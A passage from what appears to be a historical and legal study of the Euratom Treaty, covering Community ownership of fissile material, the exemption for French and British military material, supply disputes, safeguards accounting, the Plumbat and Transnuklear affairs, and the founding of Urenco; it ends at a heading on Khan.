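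A German appeal court in Oldenburg asked the Court of Justice whether enrichment counted as "processing" under Article 75, one of eleven questions listed in eu.caselaw.bg's *Дело C-123/04* (2006). According to Grunwald, France and the Commission had disagreed about this for decades. France thought enrichment was processing, while the Commission and the Supply Agency thought an enrichment plant produced new material, because most of the added value arose in the Community. On their view, even foreign customers' contracts had to involve the Agency.

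The Court agreed with France in September 2006. In its five answers, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006), it also allowed for how enrichment plants work. The uranium a customer gets back need not come from the uranium it sent, as long as the quantity and quality correspond. The plant may even acquire title to the feed and transfer title to the product later. The Court added that a foreign company does not become subject to Euratom's rules on companies merely by storing or trading enriched uranium in the Community.

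The judgment limited both the Supply Agency's monopoly and the Community's ownership. Under Article 75, the ownership chapter does not apply to material that a European plant processes for a foreign customer and then returns. A German store could therefore hold two identical cylinders of LEU, one owned by the Community and the other by a Brazilian company. Inspectors would check both, but for the foreign material, inspection is the treaty's only safeguard against diversion while it is in Europe.

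The Oldenburg court had also asked whether someone could hold ordinary German title to material that the Community owned under Article 86, and whether the right of use under Article 87 was a special kind of property right that existed alongside German ones. None of the five answers addresses either question. They also don't settle whether enrichment counts as "production" under Article 86, which the court had asked separately.

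### What is left of ownership

Lawyers can read the ownership in Article 86 as genuine, as a public power of control under another name, or as a fiction. The case for genuine ownership starts with the plain wording, "Special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community". Mathijsen pointed out that, in practice, ownership prevents holders from selling the material outright and lets Euratom reclaim it after an unauthorised export. Nobody can seize the material, or subject it to any other legal or administrative measure of constraint, without the Court of Justice's authorisation, so a bankrupt power company's creditors couldn't simply take the plutonium and sell it.

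Mathijsen preferred the second reading and called the Community's rights "essentially, of an administrative nature". This reading had a practical advantage in 1961. The US government kept title to the enriched uranium it leased out, and some people thought Article 86 would prevent Euratom from accepting it on those terms. Euratom would then have had to buy the uranium, which cost more than leasing at the time. If the Community's ownership was administrative, the American owner could keep its title too. Having two owners of the same uranium is workable if one of them mainly has a right to supervise, though it makes little sense in ordinary property law.

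The European Court of Justice's *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), usually called Ruling 1/78, is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it, since an owner and a regulator would both have good reason to insist on a say in how others guard nuclear material. Belgium had asked whether member states could join an IAEA convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage without the Community. The ruling's summary treats the issue as one of powers. The convention contained obligations that required the Community to use its own powers. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament that the Community therefore had to be associated with member states in accepting the convention (Hansard, 1979).

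A stronger claim is that the Community's ownership is a fiction. The holder uses the material, profits from it and bears the losses, while the Community's ownership is recorded in an account that balances at zero. Mathijsen acknowledged the problem and asked what the Community's right could mean "when all the attributes of property belong to others". His political explanation was that private ownership of nuclear material had seemed unacceptable when the treaty was drafted. Euratom has kept this form of ownership, although the United States, its model, gave it up in 1964.

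Without Article 86, the inspectors would keep their right of access, and the Supply Agency would still have to conclude contracts. The Commission could also still take material away from a company that broke the rules, since Article 83 already lets it take natural uranium, which the Community has never owned. By contrast, Brush points out that American law let private companies make supply agreements with one another even while the government owned the material. Ownership therefore does not automatically bring control over trade, and Euratom needed separate rules for that.

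Without Article 86, the Community would lose its claim as owner to material that had left without permission, and the protection against seizure that comes with its title. Both could matter in a bankruptcy or a smuggling case. Calling the ownership a "fiction" is therefore too strong, but these legal advantages are modest for a rule that nearly prevented agreement on the treaty. The inspectors do most of the work of confining the material, and the Supply Agency has most of the control over access to it.

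The secretariat of the 1957 negotiations had hoped that ownership would also let the Community deal with new technology. Article 87 largely defeats that purpose. It gives holders unlimited use of the material, subject to their obligations under the treaty, so the Community generally has to base a new restriction on those obligations and not on its ownership alone. The Council can change the ownership chapter under Article 90 without negotiating a new treaty, but it must act unanimously, so any member state can stop the Community from taking back more of the rights that its ownership might seem to imply.

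## The exemption for French and British weapons material

France was working towards a bomb while it negotiated the Euratom Treaty, so its five partners had to decide whether Euratom would control the plutonium and enriched uranium in a member's weapons programme as well as the material in civil use. They settled for civil material only. Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, came under the same rule when it joined in 1973.

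### How France kept its programme out

Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, at first supported Monnet's plan for a purely peaceful Euratom. On 31 January 1956 he renounced French nuclear weapons. According to Ozga, parts of the French government feared a German bomb. If France kept the right to make weapons, West Germany could claim the same right as an equal member. A ban on weapons for all members would avoid this.

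The renunciation did not last. In *Euratom and France's military plans*, Deschamps describes opposition from senior officers and from Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the French atomic energy authority and thought the military programme should come first. The authority became more favourable to Euratom when its managers saw that the six countries might share the cost of power stations and an enrichment plant, leaving France more of its own money to spend on weapons. But French leaders would join only if Euratom stayed out of their weapons research.

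Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who chaired the talks, proposed that members make no nuclear weapons for several years. France agreed to four years but insisted that every member except West Germany be free to continue weapons research in the meantime. On those terms, France could have designed a bomb during the pause and built it afterwards.

The Paris agreements of October 1954 already barred West Germany from developing nuclear weapons, and its government objected to Euratom rules that would bind German plants and spare French ones. The German government feared that France would use military secrecy as an excuse to avoid inspections and withhold research results, while France's partners indirectly helped it build a bomb.

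The Suez crisis made France less willing to compromise. In late 1956 American and Soviet pressure forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt, and French leaders concluded that they needed nuclear weapons as soon as possible. They insisted that the National Assembly would never ratify a treaty that ruled them out. In January 1957 Adenauer accepted that Euratom would not supervise plants involved in national defence, because he wanted the common market talks to succeed.

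The Americans had expected stricter rules. In December 1956 the State Department presumed Euratom would have access to French weapons research and any finished weapons. As late as March 1957, American officials thought Euratom would own and control all material until someone withdrew it to make a weapon.

### Where inspection stops

Article 84 of the treaty, in the *Consolidated version*, first bans discrimination based on the intended use of the material. Its third paragraph exempts material for defence while it is "being specially processed for this purpose" and, after that processing, while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

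At least on the wording of Article 84, a military purpose alone does not exempt material from inspection. The exemption also depends on "special" processing, which the article does not define. Plutonium for a bomb passes through a reactor, a reprocessing plant and then a weapons plant that shapes it into parts. If "special" processing starts at the weapons plant, inspectors can count the plutonium until it arrives there, but if it starts when someone runs a reactor to make plutonium for bombs, they never see it.

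The Commission preferred the first reading and asked to inspect every French nuclear plant except those actually making weapons. France replied that the exemption covered every stage of production whenever the aim was weapons. In 1961 it fiercely opposed inspection of its military production, including the plutonium plant at Marcoule and the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. Ozga concludes that France kept the inspectors out.

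Current legal opinion is closer to the French position. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that material intended for military purposes in a nuclear-weapon state falls under national authority, and that those purposes are not limited to weapons. All nuclear material in the other member states stays under Euratom inspection. Article 84 doesn't distinguish between nuclear-weapon states and other states because the Euratom treaty is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which introduced that distinction.

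Because the Community owns only material subject to safeguards, its ownership can't serve as a second line of defence for weapons material.

### The Jason reactor

In 2005 the Court of Justice extended the military exclusion well beyond inspection. The case concerned Jason, a reactor that the British Ministry of Defence ran at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996 for training and for research on submarine propulsion. The Commission wanted general data on how Britain would dispose of the radioactive waste from dismantling it. Article 37 requires member states to supply such data, but Britain refused.

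*Commission of the European Communities, applicant, v. United Kingdom* (2005), a case summary on the environmental law portal InforMEA, sets out the arguments. The Commission argued that Article 37 exists to protect other member states from contamination, and that waste from a military reactor can also contaminate them. Britain answered that the treaty covers only civil uses of nuclear energy. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Leendert Geelhoed, the advocate general who advised the judges, sided with the Commission, provided that the data did not compromise essential national security interests.

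The judges sided with Britain. They noted that the treaty's preamble mentions peace and prosperity, but they relied mainly on the Euratom Treaty's lack of exceptions to protect members' defence interests. The treaty founding the European Economic Community, which the same states signed on the same day, has such exceptions. The Court inferred that the Euratom Treaty did not cover military activities at all.

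The missing clause could also support the opposite conclusion, that the drafters had allowed no general exception for defence. Article 84 also weakens the Court's reading, because there was little reason to exempt defence material from inspection if the whole treaty already excluded it. Still, the Court's conclusion fits the politics of 1957 better. France had refused to let Euratom supervise its military programme, and it would hardly have wanted the Commission to gain authority over that programme through the rules on waste.

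The Court dismissed the case and left France to bear its own costs (Times Higher Education, 2005). It also suggested that the Commission might be able to request the data under a different treaty power, with the Council's support.

### The agreements with the IAEA

Although the NPT did not oblige them to accept inspection, Britain and France each made a voluntary agreement with the IAEA and Euratom:

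| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 6 September 1976 | 27 July 1978 |
| In force | 14 August 1978 | 12 September 1981 |
| Material covered | All, apart from exclusions for national security | Whatever France designates |
| Withdrawal | Allowed for national security, after notice | Allowed after notice |

Britain made its offer to encourage other countries to join the NPT. It wanted to show them that accepting inspectors would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. The government told Parliament that the agreement was not intended to assure other governments that civil material would stay out of defence (Hansard, 1983).

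France wanted even more freedom. It had not signed the NPT, and it asked for an agreement with no direct or indirect effect on material that it had not chosen to submit, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1977). The final text, the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981), lets France at any time remove a site from the list of those open to inspection. But if France has other agreements that call for IAEA safeguards, it must keep material of at least equivalent quantity and composition under inspection, though not necessarily the same material.

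The IAEA chooses which sites on each country's list to inspect. It verifies Euratom's results and makes some of its own observations. In 2017 the British sites it had chosen included the Capenhurst enrichment plant and parts of Sellafield that held separated plutonium, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017). Euratom covered far more. It safeguarded more than 100 British facilities and other holders of nuclear material, and carried out about 220 inspections in 2014.

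### What Britain withdrew

Britain normally had to give ten days' notice before withdrawing material, and could not withdraw anything that a foreign supplier had restricted to civil use. For years the public could not tell how Britain used its right to withdraw material. In 1990 a minister refused to publish details, saying that publication would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1990).

The government later disclosed that it had sent 571 notifications between May 1979 and January 1994, according to Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement*, and 591 by July 1998 (Hansard, 1998). Most covered material that went to defence sites for processing and then came back, or permanent transfers of material such as depleted uranium for radiation shielding. Seventy of the notifications up to early 1994 involved plutonium. The government said in Hansard (1994) that these covered small samples or temporary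 exchanges, with no net transfer of plutonium out of safeguards.

These were the government's own descriptions. If plutonium goes to a defence site and the same quantity returns, the net figure is zero, even though civilian inspectors cannot follow the material while it is there.

The rules became tighter after a defence review in 1998. The British government promised to withdraw from safeguards only small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives, and in Hansard (2000) it announced detailed figures for past withdrawals and annual figures from then on. In July and August 1998, it also placed about 4.1 tonnes of surplus defence plutonium under safeguards.

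Recent withdrawals have been small. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) listed 1.6 grams of highly enriched uranium for radiation detectors among the withdrawals for 2018. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025* lists 29 notifications. Twenty-six covered 408 kg of depleted uranium, in shielded containers that defence sites borrowed while replacing old radioactive sources. The other three covered 5 grams of uranium and less than a milligram of plutonium and uranium together. None of the 29 involved enriched uranium.

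The figures do not show how much material Britain used for weapons, because much of it had never been under civil inspection. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross supplied both electricity for the national grid and plutonium for bombs. A single plant at Sellafield reprocessed their fuel along with fuel from civil power stations. Britain announced in 1995 that it had stopped producing fissile material for explosives, and Calder Hall then operated under Euratom safeguards. Britain needed a new agreement with the IAEA after leaving Euratom, and that agreement keeps the exclusion for national security.

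### What Euratom still inspects in France

Euratom inspects France's civil nuclear material in the same way as Germany's or Spain's, which goes further than the NPT requires. The Commission can also punish French operators, and in 1994 it gave a plant at Cadarache a warning.

Sites with both civil and military work are harder to inspect. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) acknowledges that some French installations, parts of installations and materials may be involved in production for defence, and it provides special procedures for them. Inspectors may therefore be able to enter only part of a site.

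Good civil accounts still help. If 10 kg of plutonium moves from a civil store to a military workshop, the store's records should show the loss, even though nobody from Euratom can follow the plutonium. But civil accounts cannot show material that never enters them. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Euratom does not routinely use the methods that might reveal undeclared activities, such as environmental radioactivity analysis.

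### Whether the exemption was worth it

The main defence of the exemption is that France would not have joined without it. The threat to stay out was believable, because the French parliament had rejected the plan for a European army in 1954. Without France, Euratom would have lacked the member with the most advanced nuclear programme. French membership allowed the Community to inspect French civil material as well as all nuclear material in the five other countries.

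The Dutch warned at the time that a military programme outside Euratom would "break down the whole conception of control". The US Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that, without access to military plants, inspectors could not know whether other material was secretly entering the military programme. Ozga adds that Euratom's secrecy made the Soviet Union more suspicious, since the Soviets could not check what was happening inside.

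The exemption covered France before it had nuclear weapons. Britain already had them when it joined Euratom in 1973, but France did not test its first bomb until February 1960, more than two years after the treaty came into force. For France, then, Euratom failed the test of confinement. But France would probably have built the bomb without Euratom too, so the failure is much clearer when Euratom is compared with Monnet's original plan, which France had rejected, than with having no treaty.

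Another, less visible problem was that help for a civil programme can support a military one without any material moving between them. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 200, leaving 100 for weapons. If its partners supply 200 tonnes for the power stations, it can use all 300 tonnes of its own for weapons. Inspectors could confirm that every imported kilogram went to a power station, and the military programme would still have three times as much uranium as before. Shared funding can have the same effect, as French officials hoped it would, but Deschamps gives no figure for how much money Euratom freed.

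## How the Euratom rules worked in practice, 1958–1990s

Outside the French weapons programme, Euratom had to get fuel for its members' reactors and keep track of it afterwards. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, so getting fuel was the easier task. It took much longer to persuade other countries to trust European inspectors in European plants.

### The American bargain of 1958

In the late 1950s the United States was the only large source of enriched uranium available to the six members. Euratom and the US government signed a framework agreement in the summer of 1958 and a more detailed one that November. They planned to build American-designed power reactors with a total output of about 1,000 megawatts by the end of 1963. The United States offered to lend up to $135 million, and Congress authorised the sale or lease of enriched uranium containing 30,000 kg of uranium-235, to be delivered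 over 20 years.

The two sides argued most about inspection. The United States normally kept the right to inspect how customers used the material it supplied. According to Ozga, Euratom wanted to protect its industry's commercial secrets, and Monnet found it "intolerable" that Europe should accept controls that the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union did not. American negotiators became convinced that Euratom would break off the talks before it let in American or IAEA inspectors, so they gave way. They also gave up the rights to restrict transfers within the Community and to approve reprocessing in advance. American governments later regretted the concession on reprocessing, and this led to a long dispute from 1978.

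In return, Euratom accepted American advice on designing its inspection system and promised not to export the material without American permission. It also agreed to consult the IAEA on making their inspection systems compatible, and to offer the IAEA first refusal on surplus plutonium from American-fuelled reactors. The agreement provided for talks about the IAEA taking over inspection of the joint programme, but Euratom never started them.

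The United States sold the low-enriched uranium at reduced prices. Ozga explains that the low prices were meant to create a market for enriched fuel and discourage Europeans from building their own enrichment plants. Fuel banks later relied on the same reasoning, that a country with a cheap and dependable supply has less need for its own enrichment plant.

The joint programme produced three power stations, at Garigliano in Italy, Gundremmingen in West Germany and Chooz in France. Together they had roughly two-thirds of the planned output, and only Garigliano was nearly ready by the deadline. Cheap oil had made nuclear power less attractive. Fuel was available, but there were fewer reactors to use it than expected.

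In 1957 supporters of Euratom ownership predicted that it would help persuade the Americans to accept European inspectors. The Americans did accept them, and ownership may have helped, but the US government also had other reasons. It wanted to please NATO allies who had no nuclear weapons, considered the six member states trustworthy and believed, wrongly, that Euratom would follow material until someone made it into a weapon.

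### A monopoly that mostly countersigned

Under the simplified procedure of 1960, users and producers negotiated contracts and the Supply Agency approved them. This soon became the normal way to buy nuclear material. Brush notes that the early relaxation covered contracts within the Community and left the Agency's exclusive right over imports formally intact. New rules in 1975 set out a fuller version of this procedure, in which users invited offers from producers of their choice, negotiated freely and sent the contract to the Agency to sign.

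The Agency therefore kept track of who was buying what and could block a purchase by refusing to sign, but it did not choose suppliers or hold stocks for its members. This suited power companies while uranium was plentiful. The Agency never had to use the treaty's system for sharing out scarce material, so nobody learned whether it would have worked.

In 1959 France tested the Agency's authority by trying to sell material to Denmark and Sweden without the usual restriction to peaceful use. It argued that non-proliferation was a matter of national foreign policy. Euratom insisted on conditions, which stopped the Swedish sale. But France made its own arrangement with South Africa.

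A bigger challenge came when the supply chapter reached its seven-year review at the start of 1965. The Commission had proposed amendments in November 1964, but the member governments' interests differed too much for the Council to reach a decision. France concluded that the chapter had lapsed. Its atomic energy authority told French companies they no longer had to follow it, and signed contracts directly with overseas suppliers. According to InforMEA, France stopped informing the Supply Agency about its imports, supplies and processing of enriched uranium and plutonium.

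The Commission took France to the Court of Justice in 1970, in the first dispute between a Community institution and a member state over Euratom law. France had a serious argument, because Article 76 did not specify what would apply if the Council neither confirmed the old provisions nor replaced them. The German and Dutch texts clearly implied that the chapter continued, but the French and Italian texts were less clear.

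The Court ruled against France on 14 December 1971, in Case 7/71, relying more on the treaty's purpose than on the wording of Article 76. It reasoned that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and given it real powers, which could return to them only if the treaty expressly said so. The ruling preserved the Agency's monopoly, and the Council has still not replaced the supply chapter. But France had ignored the monopoly for nearly seven years, and the Agency had no means of its own to stop the contracts.

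### The Portuguese producer with uranium to sell

Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU), a Portuguese mining company, challenged the Supply Agency for intervening too little. After Portugal joined the Community in 1986, ENU struggled to sell its uranium concentrate because users could buy more cheaply elsewhere. It asked the Agency to find buyers by using its right of option and its exclusive right to conclude contracts. ENU argued that the treaty gave Community producers preference over imports, and that the simplified procedure had unlawfully replaced the central matching of supply and demand in Article 60.

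When the Agency did not place the uranium, ENU complained to the Commission, which did not decide within the month allowed. In February 1993 the Court of Justice ruled this failure unlawful. The Commission rejected ENU's requests that July. ENU challenged the rejection and lost in 1995, then lost its appeal in 1997.

The judges accepted the simplified procedure and gave the Agency wide discretion over supply policy. They found no general rule that users must buy European uranium first. The Agency had to meet users' orders unless there was a legal or material obstacle, and a cheaper offer from abroad did not count as one.

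"Equal access" under the Euratom Treaty is mainly a promise to buyers. This kept fuel cheap in the 1980s and 1990s, but a common buyer with no duty to support local producers may find fewer of them left when it needs them.

### How the inspectors count

Euratom's first inspection regulations, issued in 1959, required operators to describe their plants (No 7) and account for their nuclear material (No 8). Ozga mentions that in the early years some companies reported late, incompletely or not at all. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) combined the two regulations and set out most of the method that inspectors still use.

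Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". Operators must measure everything that enters or leaves an area and count what is inside at regular intervals. The records give a book inventory, the count gives a physical inventory, and the difference is called material unaccounted for. A fuel factory might have these figures for one year, chosen here for illustration:

| | Uranium |
|---|---|
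| Physical inventory in January | 10,000 kg |
| Received during the year | + 4,000 kg |
| Shipped during the year | − 3,900 kg |
| Book inventory in December | 10,100 kg |
| Physical inventory in December | 10,094 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 6 kg |

A gap of 6 kg can arise without theft, because scales and laboratory tests have errors and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. If the plant can measure its stock to within 0.1%, or about 10 kg, a 6 kg gap is unremarkable. Measurement error is a bigger problem with plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, and a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg a year could lose that much within an error of 0.1%. Accounts are not enough at such a plant, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and their own measuring equipment, as the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* describes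 for large installations.

Under the 1976 regulation, operators had to report changes in their stocks within 15 days of the end of the month, and suspected large losses without delay. They also had to give advance notice of exports above one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights material by how useful it would be for a weapon. Under the current rules, one effective kilogram is 1 kg of plutonium, about 494 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

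The Commission decides how these duties apply at each site after consulting the operator and the government concerned. The IAEA has to negotiate the equivalent documents, which gives a reluctant state more room to bargain.

### The objection that Europe was inspecting itself

Critics of the 1958 bargain objected that it let a group of countries certify its own good behaviour. A shared interest in selling reactors or avoiding scandal might discourage members from asking each other hard questions. If Euratom covered something up, nobody outside would have the access to prove it.

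Europeans had two main answers. The Commission employed the inspectors, and no national government could give them orders. The members also had reasons to watch one another, since France in particular wanted to be sure West Germany was not building a bomb. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, accepts that the system helped to restrain Germany but thinks its main purpose was economic. It let Europeans import American material without American inspectors, whose presence they regarded as infringing Euratom's sovereignty.

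These answers could reassure Euratom's members more than outsiders, and Euratom gave outsiders little help. According to Ozga, it steered American reviews towards its headquarters and did not let US officials see inspection reports or compare its records with the material in the plants. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge how well the system worked.

Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, raised a different objection to outside checks in 1958, when he told the Americans that IAEA inspection would bring people from the Soviet bloc into the heart of Europe. The Soviet Union also offered no access in return. US officials feared that the American concession would lead Japan to ask for the same treatment, and Japan did insist on terms comparable to Euratom's when it negotiated its own agreement with the IAEA in the 1970s.

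### The 1973 agreement with the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forced a compromise because it required states without nuclear weapons that joined to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's members had secured a clause that let states make their safeguards agreements as a group. On 5 April 1973, Euratom and seven of its members (Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) signed such an agreement with the IAEA. It came into force on 21 February 1977.

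Euratom kept its inspectors and its accounts. It collects reports from operators, checks them and passes them to the IAEA, which verifies the findings with "independent measurements and observations". The IAEA must take account of how effective Euratom's system is and avoid unnecessary duplication. By adding an outside check, the agreement answered much of the objection that Euratom amounted to self-inspection, at least for declared material in the countries that joined it.

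Under the first working arrangements, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did to plants with natural or low-enriched uranium, and had them watch the Euratom inspectors work. At enrichment plants, and wherever there was separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two agencies worked in joint teams. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes the result as systematic duplication and unnecessary cost.

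In April 1992 the two organisations agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Its main rule was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each side could still reach its own conclusions. They also began to share laboratories, training and equipment.

By then, inspectors had discovered that Iraq, despite its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, had run a secret weapons programme using undeclared sites. Since 30 April 2004, an additional protocol for Euratom's members has let the IAEA look for undeclared activities, sometimes at less than two hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Euratom's role under the protocol is fairly small. Short-notice inspections have also complicated its partnership with the IAEA, because Euratom must keep inspectors on standby to join visits announced only a day or two ahead.

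### Recent rules and results

The current inspection regulation has applied since 6 July 2025. A 2022 evaluation found that the previous regulation, from 2005, was successful but gradually becoming less effective as technology changed (European Commission, 2025). The new regulation requires electronic reporting and requires less from holders of small amounts of nuclear material. Designers of certain complex plants must now plan for inspection before construction. The regulation also adds forms for deep waste repositories and new types of reactor.

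Inspectors usually tell operators when they are coming, since secretly removing fuel from a power reactor is difficult. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021. It also lists the Commission's sanctions on companies and other operators, eight between 1990 and 2006 and one in 2021. All but one were warnings. The Commission has never used its strongest sanction, taking away a company's nuclear material.

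The exception was Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company in Germany that the Commission placed under outside administration in 1990, after low-enriched uranium left its plant for the United States by mistake. The Community owned the uranium because it was special fissile material, but the Commission acted under Article 83, which lets it punish breaches of the inspection rules whether or not the Community owns the material.

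The 2021 warning followed an IAEA visit that found nuclear material missing from the official accounts. The operator had reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but inspectors found it badly stored on the site. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency does not regard this as diversion, but the accounts were wrong and Euratom had not corrected them. The discovery depended on the wider access that the additional protocol gives the IAEA. The Commission's power to issue a warning was also useful, because the IAEA took no enforcement measures of its own.

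The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states worldwide remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. This is the agency's strongest finding because it covers both declared and undeclared material. The IAEA must reach this conclusion about a country before moving it to "integrated safeguards", which usually means fewer routine inspections. Södersten reports that the agency has gradually introduced integrated safeguards in EU member states.

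### The Plumbat affair, 1968

On 17 November 1968 the cargo ship *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate in 560 drums marked "Plumbat", a name that suggested lead. A Belgian mining company had sold the uranium to Asmara Chemie, a small German chemical firm, and Euratom had cleared the deal. According to the papers, the cargo was bound for Genoa, where a Milan paint manufacturer was supposed to receive it for processing.

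The ship never reached Genoa. It arrived at the Turkish port of Iskenderun in early December with an empty hold. According to most accounts, the crew had transferred the drums to an Israeli ship in the eastern Mediterranean, and the uranium went to Israel's reactor at Dimona, which makes plutonium. Israel has never confirmed this. Euratom noticed the loss some months later, when the Milan company had still not received its delivery. Euratom had no police powers, and the governments that had them kept the affair quiet. The public learned of it only in 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former US Senate staff member, described it at a conference.

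The cargo contained roughly 170 tonnes of uranium if it was pure oxide. Because this was natural uranium, it counted as source material rather than special fissile material, so the buyer owned it, not the Community. Euratom's inspection and supply rules did apply, but they failed.

Euratom had accepted an unlikely buyer and an unlikely processor, and nobody tracked the cargo in transit. The papers described a shipment from one member state to another, so it did not look like an export. Companies already sent Euratom monthly reports in 1968, and inspectors could compare shipments with receipts, but this could reveal a missing delivery only afterwards. Even under the deadline set in 1976, the sender's report on a ship that sailed on 17 November would not have been due until mid-December, after the drums had gone.

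If the Community had owned the uranium, it could have claimed it back from whoever had it, but it would still have needed to find the drums and persuade a government outside the Community to return them. A proper check on the buyer before the ship sailed would have been far more useful.

### The Transnuklear scandal, 1987

Transnuklear, based in Hanau in West Germany, transported nuclear fuel and waste. In 1987 its parent company, Nukem, discovered secret accounts that Transnuklear managers had used to bribe staff at power stations and other customers. The payments came to about 21 million Deutschmarks over several years.

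That December, investigators found that the company had also moved waste under false descriptions. German power stations had sent waste to the Belgian nuclear research centre at Mol for treatment, and the contents of about 2,400 of the drums that came back did not match their papers. Some held traces of plutonium. The West German government withdrew Transnuklear's transport licence and in January 1988 ordered Nukem to stop work, after reports that material for weapons had gone to Pakistan or Libya. Inquiries by the European Parliament and the West German parliament found no evidence to support those reports.

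Plutonium is special fissile material even in very small amounts, so on a strict reading of Article 86 the Community owned the traces in the drums, provided they were still subject to safeguards. This ownership made no practical difference. The main causes of the fraud were bribery and poor checks on waste, which operators and inspectors had watched less closely than valuable fuel. The fraud came to light through a company's finances and the criminal investigation that followed, and investigators did not need to know who owned the plutonium.

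The rules on waste are tighter now. Under the 2025 regulation, operators must report each year on any exports or changes in location of conditioned waste, which is waste fixed in a material such as glass or cement (European Commission, 2025).

### What the record can prove

No one is publicly confirmed to have diverted a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium from Euratom's civil stocks. Smaller losses have occurred. In 2001, for example, German authorities discovered that a worker had smuggled plutonium-contaminated waste out of a disused reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe. Plumbat was a much larger diversion, but of natural uranium. The most damaging leak from a civil nuclear plant in the Community was probably the theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco's Dutch operations in the 1970s, which no rule about owning material could have prevented.

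Ownership's contribution to this record is harder to judge. Inspectors counted the material throughout the period. Most members also had little reason to want a bomb, because they had American protection through NATO and, later, obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. France wanted a bomb and built one with material the Community did not own.

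Other countries have kept civil stocks out of weapons without an international owner. Japan holds enriched uranium and separated plutonium under national and private ownership, and the IAEA inspects them. Sweden gave up its plans for a nuclear weapon in the 1960s but did not join Euratom until 1995. Its enriched uranium and plutonium became Community property then, after decades of peaceful use.

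The best case for ownership is indirect. Ownership may have made Euratom look more like the American system in 1958, and so helped it win the fuel and the freedom from American inspectors that made members willing to accept common rules. But the US government had been prepared to accept equivalent powers without legal title, so even this benefit may not have depended on ownership.

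## Shared enrichment companies and failed global talks, 1970–1987

Euratom owned the enriched uranium in its member states but none of the plants that made it. In the early 1970s several European governments began to share enrichment plants through two companies, Urenco and Eurodif. Urenco gave Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany joint control of centrifuge technology and had plants in more than one country. Eurodif had one plant, in France, and its foreign shareholders had a right to part of the output but no access to the technology.

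The founders of both companies mainly wanted cheaper fuel and less dependence on American enrichment. An expert group that reported to the IAEA in 2005 found that neither company had non-proliferation as its explicit purpose, although both contributed to it.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

In the 1960s the main enrichment method was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. West Germany and Italy suggested a common European plant in 1966, but Britain and France would not give West Germany access to their diffusion technology, according to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*. Centrifuges avoided this problem because Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each developed their own, so none of them had to teach the others from scratch.

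Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty, which the UK government published in *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), allowed each government to take an equal share in the joint companies. One company from each country therefore held a third of Urenco, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear network. The first plants, at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands, were to have a combined capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work (350,000 SWU) a year (Hansard, 1969), enough for about two large reactors. An enrichment plant on German soil was still too politically sensitive, so the first German-owned capacity went into a joint plant in the Netherlands with an international staff.

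A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the companies. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee approves the sites of major plants and decides on safeguards, secrecy and any transfer of information, equipment or material outside the three countries. The companies must follow its directives, but they make their own commercial decisions.

The treaty also requires the companies to do their best to meet every enrichment order from customers in the three countries, even if they have to build new capacity. They must meet an order if the customer's side provides whatever extra money the companies and the other governments will not.

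After the first ten years, a government can leave with one year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection continue until the partners agree on replacements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such provision for a state that withdraws.

The partners shared less than they had planned. They had already spent heavily on their own designs, and in 1974 they agreed that each could keep developing its own. At first each partner was supposed to pay a third of the cost of every plant, but the host country's share later rose to two-thirds and then to 90%. Urenco worked as three national companies until a reorganisation in 1993, which put plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. Since then, a partner that left could probably keep its existing plant running but would struggle to build new centrifuges.

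### What Khan took

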